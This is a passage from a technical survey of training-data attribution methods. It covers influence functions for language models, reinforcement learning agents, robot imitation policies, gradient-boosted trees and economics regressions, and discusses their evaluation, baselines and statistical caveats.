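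These shortcuts can affect the ranking more than the choice of Hessian does. Sindlinger and colleagues computed K-FAC scores twice, once by batching queries and once by compressing the training gradients. The two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.20 to 0.75, depending on the kind of query. When K-FAC and its eigenvalue-corrected form used the same shortcut, their correlation was at least 0.97. This check used only 16 pairs of sentences for each kind of query.

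### TrackStar

The method that Chang and colleagues propose, TrackStar, turns every gradient g into a compressed vector

u = R^(−1/2) P(g/√V),

and scores a passage by the cosine similarity between its vector and the query's:

score = uᵢ·u_q / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖u_q‖).

V is the optimiser's running average of squared gradients, with one number per parameter, and P is the random projection. R, the average outer product of the compressed gradients, replaces the Hessian H. Both vectors include the factor R^(−1/2), so their dot product includes R⁻¹ where the influence formula has H⁻¹.

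TrackStar computes R partly from the queries' own gradients. Many factual queries share a template, such as "X is located in the following country: Y", so their gradients have a large component in common. Including these gradients in R shrinks that component, which keeps a passage from ranking highly just because it resembles the template.

Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes TrackStar favour passages that are specific to the query over passages that affect many predictions. The length of uᵢ is the square root of the passage's self-influence. Suppose passage A's vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the query's and a length of 10, while passage B's has a dot product of 0.2 and a length of 1. The influence formula predicts that deleting A would have 2.5 times the effect of deleting B, but after dividing by these lengths, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.2. The division helps a great deal in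 practice, because the undivided scores often favoured long, irrelevant passages with large gradients.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested K-FAC, GradSim (the cosine similarity of compressed gradients, with no curvature), and TrackStar without the division by √V. All three divide by length, so none estimates the size of a leave-one-out effect.

### Filtering a property out of the corpus

A passage can rank highly and look plausible but may have had no effect on the model, so Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to check that the model's behaviour depended on a known set of sentences. They chose four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts that they could each test with a correct sentence and at least one incorrect one.

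| Property | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" with a quantifier | There are few cars. | There are all cars. |
| Binding reflexive | The boy hurt himself. | The boy hurt herself. |
| Wh-island | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? |
| Negative polarity item | I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. |
| Fact | Paris is in France. | Paris is in Germany. |

For each grammatical phenomenon, they trained one GPT-2-type model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences containing it. They repeated this with training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, training for one epoch each time. A model passed a query if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. They kept the queries that the full model passed and the filtered model failed, and checked whether the top ten training sentences for each query contained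 the phenomenon.

The test of factual knowledge used Common Corpus and an English Wikipedia dump of 4.8 billion tokens. A fact counted as known only if the model ranked the right answer first among all the candidates in three different wordings. For each fact that the full model knew, all sentences naming both entities, such as Paris and France, were removed from the corpus. Sentences naming only one of the two were also removed if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, because deleting every mention of a common entity like France would have changed the corpus too much.

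The study ranked training sentences by a contrast score, defined as a training sentence's influence on the correct version of a test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect version. Suppose a training sentence about a boy hurting his knee scores 0.30 for "The boy hurt himself" and 0.29 for "The boy hurt herself", while one about a king who crowned himself scores 0.12 and 0.04. The knee sentence has more influence on the correct version, but the king sentence ranks higher because its contrast score is 0.08, compared with 0.01 for the knee sentence. Subtracting removes the influence of what the two versions have in common, such as the topic of injured boys.

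The contrast requires someone to know the right answer and write a wrong one, which is often impossible when investigating an unexpected output. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but much less well for reflexives and negative polarity items.

### What the top ten contained

The next table gives the highest precision that any of the three methods achieved with the largest training sets. Precision is the average share of the top ten sentences that contained the property. The middle columns show the number of queries on which the full and filtered models disagreed.

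| Property | Only full model right | Only filtered model right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 69 | 1 | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 1 | 51% |
| Wh-islands | 191 | 49 | 50% |
| Binding reflexives | 354 | 103 | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 52 | 30 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 261 | 158 | 26% |

K-FAC was best on all four grammatical phenomena, and TrackStar was best on facts. Even a precision of 26% is far above chance. If 100 sentences support a fact and the search covers five million others, a random ranking would have a precision of about 0.002%.

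The middle columns suggest that chance is one reason precision varies so much. The full and filtered models started from the same parameters but trained on their data in different orders, with only one seed for each training set. If two models differ only by chance, each should recall about as many facts that the other misses. The filtered Wikipedia model recalled 158 facts that the full model missed, so perhaps around 60% of the 261 that only the full model recalled would have been lost without any filtering. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering itself caused some of the gains, because removing sentences about Warsaw stops it from competing with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The share due to chance is therefore uncertain, and measuring it would take several seeds. For existential "there", which had the highest precision, the filtered model gained only one query,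 so chance probably explains very little of the loss.

The filters were also imperfect. In a hand-checked sample, the wh-island filter found 62% of the sentences with that structure, and 62% of the sentences it flagged had it. Some apparent hits were therefore wrong, and the filtered model still trained on many examples of the structure.

Many of the sentences counted as misses were related to the query. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it may still help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Counting it as a miss is reasonable when testing whether the method finds reflexives, but not when asking what influenced the model.

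### The word-matching baseline

BM25, a standard search method, ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words. It uses no information about the model. Its precision on binding reflexives was 100%, compared with 30% for K-FAC. It matched the best influence method on wh-islands and did worse on everything else.

BM25's perfect score follows from the design of the test. The correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the reflexive, so subtracting their BM25 scores leaves only the weights of "himself" and "herself", and every top-ranked sentence contains "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues had also filtered reflexives by searching for those words, so each of these sentences counts as a hit. The result shows that BM25 can find sentences containing a given word, but it is little evidence of whether K-FAC found the sentences that taught the model to use reflexives.

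Contrasting a correct sentence with an incorrect one puts BM25 at a disadvantage on facts. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", subtraction removes "Paris", so BM25 searches only for "France". BM25 did much better when it ranked by the correct sentence alone.

### Length and sampling

A longer sentence usually has a lower total probability because it has more tokens, and this affects which queries count as learned. "Himself" is two tokens in these models, while the other reflexives are one. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens reduced the usable reflexive queries from 354 to 222 and raised K-FAC's precision from 30% to 46%. For negative polarity items, it left 8 of 33 queries and lowered precision from 51% to 28%. The results for existential "there" and wh-islands didn't change. The three methods kept the same order throughout, so the comparison between them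 is more trustworthy than the percentages.

Dividing gradients by their norm also favours very short sentences. Across the top-ten lists for Wikipedia facts, 22% of the sentences had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). A single name makes up most of such a sentence and so accounts for most of its gradient.

To save computation, Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of five million sentences. For grammar, the sample had the same proportion of relevant sentences as the corpus. For facts, they took five million ordinary sentences and added all the sentences they had removed for the fact in question. Wikipedia has about 39 times as many sentences as the sample, so the relevant ones had to outrank far fewer others than in a full search. Precision over all of Wikipedia would probably be below 26%.

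### Missed causes or indirect evidence

Of the ten sentences K-FAC ranked highest for each Wikipedia fact, only 19% mentioned both entities in the fact, while 66% mentioned just one, such as Paris without France. K-FAC may have missed the sentences the model learned these facts from, or the model may have learned them from less direct evidence.

The filtering experiment gives some evidence of indirect learning. The full Wikipedia model knew 659 of the facts supported by at least ten sentences, and the filtered model still knew 398 of them, or 60%. Some supporting sentences may have escaped the filter by using unusual names, but a model can also guess, since someone with a Dutch name probably speaks Dutch and a frequent answer is more likely to be right than a rare one. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work by Nadkarni and others, in which removing just the sentences that named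 both entities suppressed facts only partly.

Chang and colleagues found similar patterns in C4. For facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, which it may have inferred from the name. The top passage for that query was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The top passage for the query about where Cadillac was founded was an advertisement for a comedy podcast, which is more likely to be a retrieval error.

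In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters on invented facts, such as new functions that always return the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents that stated them. When each of 50 functions had one document, TRAK ranked the right one first for about 90% of queries and EK-FAC did so for 70%. When each function had 50 documents, the right ones made up less than 10% of TRAK's top 50 and 45% of EK-FAC's. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the query reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

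Gradient methods can therefore miss a known cause, and Yu and colleagues identified part of the reason. If p is the probability of the correct token, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p/(1 − p)).

The factor 1 − p is the size of the prediction error. If the model predicts the answer in a training document with 99% probability, that token's gradient is multiplied by 0.01. If it gives an unpredictable name elsewhere in the document a probability of 10%, the name's gradient is multiplied by 0.9. The better the model has learned a fact, the less the token that states it contributes to the document's score. The term ve in the memory perturbation equation has the same problem with memorised examples, because their errors are small.

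Yu and colleagues dropped the factor 1 − p and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, these changes together raised the share found by a plain product of gradients from 1% to 100%. Dropping the factor alone gave 35%, and changing the averaging alone gave 30%.

These models were fine-tuned on simple invented facts, so the failure rates may not apply to pretraining. But they make it unsafe to treat the 66% as a measure of how language models learn facts. The same weakness could have pushed sentences that state a fact down Sindlinger and colleagues' ranking, because the full model had already learned those facts. A more direct test would be to train two more models, one without the sentences that name both entities and one without those that name only one, and see which recalls fewer facts.

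### Finding a fact and changing a prediction

Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was also better at retrieving passages that state a given fact. They searched all of C4 for passages relevant to 5,415 facts, and used another language model to judge whether each passage stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the final model for one more step on each of the top ten passages separately, and averaged the resulting changes in the probability of the right answer.

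| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 found more passages that stated the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about 2.5 times as much as training on BM25's. In a separate search of Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, while training on TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%.

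This test measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, which can differ greatly from the effect of having left it out. If the model already reproduces a fact, another training step on the passage it learned the fact from may change little. The test also suits gradient methods because they compute products of gradients, which roughly equal the change after one small step. TrackStar's advantage is good evidence that it predicts the effect of the next step, but weaker evidence that it finds the passages responsible for what the model learned earlier.

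Removing a relevant passage can also have little effect because other passages repeat its content. If 1,000 passages contain the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a search engine should return them, but a perfect leave-one-out estimate would give each a score near zero. It might rank an odd passage with a small but unique effect above them all.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to rank five million pretraining documents for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The answer to a factual question appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For arithmetic and algebra questions, this fell to 7.4% with the smaller model and zero with the larger one. The top-ranked documents for these questions often showed how to do a similar calculation,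 so a search for the answer would have missed them.

The larger model's questions were about more obscure facts, so the difference between 55% and 30% doesn't show that the method works worse on larger models. The supporting documents may also have been missing from the sample. If a sample contains 1% of a corpus, a fact stated in 20 documents has an 18% chance of appearing in it. Each model also answered half of its factual questions wrongly, and there is little reason to expect a document with the right answer to support a wrong one.

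Ruis and colleagues checked their method by removing documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining. Accuracy fell significantly more when they removed the documents EK-FAC ranked highest than when they removed the same number chosen at random or by gradient similarity. Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on an existing set of facts, retraining with eight seeds. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 30% using the usual EK-FAC score to choose them and by 46% using the new loss and token averaging. For TRAK, changing the loss raised the drop from 8% to 40%, so the change that helped find relevant documents also helped find documents whose removal lowered accuracy.

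Other results are less encouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data in language models. Nishida and colleagues cite DATE-LM, a benchmark on which no attribution method was best at every task and results depended on the task setup.

Sindlinger and colleagues' models are small enough for a removal test on pretraining data, since reproducing all their reported experiments would take about 730 hours on a single GPU. They could delete the top-ranked sentences for the 261 Wikipedia facts, retrain with several seeds, and compare the results with those from deleting the same number of sentences chosen by BM25 or at random. Deleting ten sentences per fact would probably not be enough, because other sentences would still supply the same evidence, so they would need to remove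 hundreds.

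## Reinforcement learning, robot policies and tabular data

In online reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, trains on it, and then collects a new batch with the updated policy. Its training data therefore depends on its policy, unlike the fixed corpus that the language models in the pretraining tests learned from. Removing one experience changes the policy, so the agent collects different data for the rest of training.

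Influence functions assume that removing one example leaves the others unchanged, which holds when an agent learns from a fixed log of past experience. According to *D'BEAST* (2026), Deshmukh and others trained an agent on recorded data and retrained it without each cluster of trajectories in turn. *D'BEAST* itself, built for driving agents, replays a fixed log exactly, so it can remove a whole training update or only the penalty for a dangerous event. Neither approach estimates what happens when the agent keeps collecting data.

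### Removing an experience when the agent collects its own data

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate the effect of removing one record from one training step and then continuing training, with each new policy collecting its own data. Their estimate extends the recursion for unrolled differentiation. Let r be the rate at which the parameters change as the record loses weight, and let r₀ be the value of r when the current round of data collection began. Each training step in a later round gives

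r ← (I − ηH)r + Br₀.

The first term carries the change through later training steps, as before. The second accounts for the change in the data:

Br₀ = −η × average over the batch of gₓ(∇log π(x)·r₀),

where gₓ is the gradient for record x and π(x) is the probability of the action in it. The product in brackets is the relative change in that probability. If the altered policy is 10% more likely to go left in some state, later batches contain about 10% more records of going left there, and their gradients count for 10% more.

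The exact formula uses the probability of the whole record, including the state, but Liu and colleagues use only the probability of the action. Their estimate therefore accounts for changes in how the agent acts in a given state, but not for changes in which states it reaches.

They compared the estimates with retraining in FrozenLake, in which an agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The standard version has 16 squares and four moves. They used 256 retraining runs to estimate the true effects of single removals, with the agent collecting new data each time. They also removed random groups of 4,096 samples in two larger tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah, in which simulated robots learn to run. For each of 100 groups, they averaged over 32 retraining runs. The table gives the estimates' correlations with the measured effects, with standard errors. The correlations are Pearson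 for FrozenLake and Spearman for the other two tasks.

| Method | FrozenLake, single removals | Ant, groups | HalfCheetah, groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-IF, full | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| RL-IF, ignoring changes in later data | 0.46 ± 0.16 | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| TracIn | 0.54 ± 0.17 | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |

The full method had the highest correlation in FrozenLake, but the evidence that it is better is weak. If the errors are independent, it led the version without the second term by about 1.4 standard errors and TracIn by about 0.9. Comparing the methods within each seed might be more conclusive. In Ant and HalfCheetah, the second term made no difference, and even the better correlations were low.

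Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to the learning rate, which was 50 times higher in FrozenLake, and to the curvature of the loss, which was much lower there. A related reason may be the penalty for moving away from the policy that collected the data, since a policy that changes little collects much the same data. In their listed settings, this penalty was used in Ant and HalfCheetah but set to zero in FrozenLake.

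These comparisons also covered only two rounds of data collection, whereas a full Ant run has 500, and changes in the data could build up over many rounds. In a separate test over one to five rounds, RL-IF stayed close to the retrained results while TracIn did well only for one round, but that test kept the later data fixed. Nobody has measured how much the changed data matter over a whole run.

For practical use, Liu and colleagues drop the second term. They train for up to five rounds, score the records, discard some of the most harmful (usually 10%), and repeat the training on the rest. Across six tasks, this reduced the experience needed to match ordinary training by about 43% on average. It saved less time, because scoring and repeated training roughly doubled the computation per round in several tasks. In Ant and FrozenLake, the method took slightly longer overall than ordinary training.

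### Why held-out loss is a poor target for robots

Many robot policies learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task, and a network learns to predict their actions from camera images and joint positions. The training set is again fixed, but the usual query, loss on held-out demonstrations, does not measure whether the robot completes the task.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained several kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm and drop it in a basket. Cowling compared the policies' errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 real attempts. The kind of policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its rest position. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the person in them always moves the arm.

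Cowling measured the errors over different lengths of time for different policies, so they are not quite directly comparable. Cutting the idle moments from the start of each demonstration gives a cleaner example. This change to the training data raised one kind of policy's success from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, but the held-out error did not reflect the improvement. An influence score based on held-out loss would probably have missed the benefit too.

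### Scoring demonstrations by task success

In *CUPID* (2025), Agia, Sinha and colleagues replaced the held-out loss with the expected return, the average result over whole attempts, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as −1. Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), describes the method and its tests in detail.

The return depends on the physical world, which nobody can differentiate. A standard identity from reinforcement learning avoids the problem:

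gradient of expected return = average over attempts of R × (sum of ∇log π(a|s) over all steps),

where R is the result of the attempt, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The right-hand side needs only the results and the policy's own probabilities. If g_J is this gradient and gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on demonstration i, the influence formula gives

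change in expected return after removing demonstration i ≈ g_JᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

A demonstration gets a good score if training on it made the actions in successful attempts more likely, and a bad score if it made the actions in failed attempts more likely.

Agia tested this on a real robot arm with 120 to 160 demonstrations per task, using 25 attempts to compute the scores and 25 to test each retrained policy. In one task, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf. The training data contained many horizontal pulls in front of a white background, so the policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white, even if another book was on top. Selecting demonstrations with CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84%, or from 11 to 21 successes. This difference is too large to attribute to chance in the attempts, although variation between training runs could account for some of it.

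In another task, the robot had to tuck a bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up first. Before testing, the researchers changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy slid the bin every time and never succeeded. The policy trained on demonstrations selected with CUPID succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

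The formula doesn't really explain this second result. If a policy always fails, a small change to its parameters leaves the expected return at −1, so the true gradient is zero. With 25 failures and no successes, the score can only penalise demonstrations that led the robot to do what it did. Penalising them helped because the data also contained a strategy that worked. If the robot had failed because of something like a badly placed camera, the same score might have removed good demonstrations.

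Removing data did not always help. Agia found that removing almost any demonstration lowered success on Square, a simulated task in which a robot places a nut on a peg. On an easier task, lifting a cube, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance.

Every success rate here comes from a retrained policy, so the tests show whether the selected data are useful. Agia does not compare the predicted and actual changes in return for individual demonstrations, so we can't tell from these tests whether the scores are accurate.

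### Comparisons with simpler selection

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, wrote their own version of CUPID and compared it with random selection and with keeping the shortest demonstrations. They used 300 successful demonstrations of Square from people of varying skill. The table gives the average success rate of the retrained policies.

| Demonstrations kept | CUPID | Shortest | Random |
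|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.8% | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 70.7% |
| 75% | 82.0% | 80.4% | 76.3% |

With all the demonstrations, the success rate was 79.7%. CUPID's lead over random selection was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At 75%, its gain over the full data was 2.3 percentage points (95% interval −1.5 to 6.1), so a useful improvement remains possible. But keeping the shortest demonstrations worked about as well and requires only counting steps, while the CUPID scores took 36 GPU-hours.

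The scores also depended heavily on the policy used to compute them. Xu, Chen and colleagues trained three policies and scored the demonstrations separately with each, and the resulting rankings had pairwise correlations of only 0.16 to 0.31. Both the policies and their attempts differed, and either could have contributed to the disagreement. The researchers averaged the rankings, which should help, but a ranking from one policy does not reliably identify which demonstrations are harmful.

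Square may be an unfavourable test, since Agia also found little to gain from removing data there. The results on the book and bin tasks were much better, probably because each of those datasets contained a specific flaw that the robot's failures exposed. Episode length might not have revealed either flaw.

*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a robot model with billions of parameters that learns many tasks together. A single ranking of all demonstrations can favour tasks with large gradients and leave others with too little data. ATHENA therefore ranks each demonstration once by its effect on its own task and once by its effect on the others, then multiplies scores based on the two ranks. Compressing the gradients and approximating the inverse Hessian cut the computation for 50 simulated tasks from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26.

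On six real tasks, the model succeeded in 68% of attempts when trained on the two thirds of demonstrations that ATHENA chose, 60% when trained on all of them, and 50% when trained on a random two thirds. Each task had 25 attempts, so these rates correspond to 102, 90 and 75 successes out of 150. The advantage over random selection is about three standard errors, but the advantage over using all the data is only about 1.4, even before allowing for differences between training runs.

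Held-out loss can still be a useful target when some demonstrations are failures. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) started with 100 demonstrations of a robot grasping a banana, 40 of which had failed. They compared the gradient of each step in a demonstration with the gradients of all steps in ten successful held-out demonstrations, took the highest cosine similarity, and averaged these values to score the demonstration. Policies trained on the 60 highest-scoring demonstrations succeeded in 86.7% of attempts, compared with 56.7% for the best competing selection method.

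Using the highest similarity worked better than averaging over all held-out steps, because most of those steps show a different part of the movement. But the resulting score no longer estimates a leave-one-out effect on the held-out loss. Distinguishing failed grasps from successful ones is also easier than choosing among successful demonstrations, and Lee, Min and colleagues used the known number of successes to decide how many to keep.

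### Decision trees

For tabular data, such as bank records, people often use gradient-boosted decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree sends each example left or right at a series of splits, such as "income above $40,000", until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. Boosting adds up many trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Gradually reducing a training example's weight can change the numbers in the leaves smoothly, but any change to the splits is abrupt.

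Suppose we fit a tree with one split to the four points from the linear regression example. The best split is at 3.5, halfway between x = 3 and x = 4, and each side predicts the average of its labels, which is 2 on the left and 8 on the right. The prediction at x = 3.2 is 2. If we remove (3,3) and keep the split where it is, the prediction falls by 0.5, and the first-order estimate of this fall is 0.33. But if we refit the tree, the split moves to 3, halfway between x = 2 and x = 4, which puts x = 3.2 on the right and raises its prediction by 6. The split stays at 3.5 for any weight on (3,3) above zero, so no derivative can predict the jump.

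Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, keep the splits fixed and differentiate only the leaf values. Their main method, BoostIn, adapts TracIn by treating each tree as a training step:

score = sum over shared leaves of (gradient of the query's loss) × η × (rate of change of the leaf value with example i's weight).

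A leaf is shared if the training example and the query both reach it, and a tree in which they reach different leaves adds nothing to the score. The gradient is with respect to the model's prediction. An older method, LeafInfluence, also keeps the splits fixed but tracks how a changed leaf value affects the errors that later trees fit, which takes far more computation.

They compared these methods on 22 datasets with four widely used boosting programs. BoostIn did as well as or better than the existing methods and was about 10,000 times faster. Ignoring changes to the splits therefore did less harm in practice than the one-split example might suggest. With many trees, a single example probably moves only some of the splits, and most queries are not close to those splits.

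They also tested ranking examples by leave-one-out retraining. This was consistently good at finding the single most influential example for a prediction but poor at finding the most influential set, because removing one example at a time misses groups whose members can replace one another.

### Dropping data from a published regression

Regression in economics meets the assumptions behind influence functions unusually well because the model has a single best fit. Refitting it takes seconds, but there are too many possible removals to test each one this way. An economist may want to know whether any small set of observations determines a study's conclusion, and there are about 10⁵¹ ways to choose 15 households from 16,560.

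Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use influence functions to search for such a set. They estimate how much removing each observation would change the result, sort the estimated changes, and add them up from the top until the total is enough to reverse the conclusion. They then refit the regression without those observations. The result of interest can be a coefficient or one end of its confidence interval, so they can look for changes in sign or in statistical significance.

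One of their examples is Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman's randomised study of small loans in Mexico, which covered 16,560 households. It found no clear effect of access to loans on household business profit. The table gives the estimated effect after refitting, in dollars per two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power.

| Households removed | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.55 | 5.88 |
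| 1 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| 14 | −10.96 | 5.57 |
| 15 | 7.03 | 2.55 |

Removing one household changes the sign of the loans' estimated effect. Removing 14 makes the loans look significantly harmful, while removing a different 15, less than 0.1% of the sample, makes them look significantly beneficial.

The influence estimate of the coefficient is very accurate here. About half the households were offered loans, so each has a leverage of roughly 1 in 8,000, and the first-order error for a single removal is about 0.01%. The household has a large effect because its residual is large. To move the average of 8,000 households by $4.95, it must have had a profit or loss of around $41,000 in two weeks. The first-order estimate is less accurate for the standard error, which changes less smoothly. From the reported figures, it would predict a fall of about 2.1, while refitting gives 2.7. Refitting is therefore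 particularly useful for claims about significance.

If refitting the model without the selected observations changes the conclusion, that proves the conclusion depends on them, however the search found them. Failing to find such a set is much weaker evidence that the conclusion is robust, because adding up individual influence estimates can miss a smaller or more damaging set.

Broderick and colleagues found that removing less than 1% of the data could overturn results in several influential economics papers, while other results were robust. A result can be this sensitive even when its standard error is small. Suppose a million measurements follow a perfect bell curve with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 20 standard errors above zero, but removing the highest 1% of the measurements lowers it to about −0.007. Collecting more data would shrink the standard error without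 changing the effect of removing 1%. None of these measurements is an error or an outlier, so the sensitivity is not a reason to delete them. The sensitivity matters if the people missing from the sample, or the people a policy would reach, might differ from the sample in a similar way.
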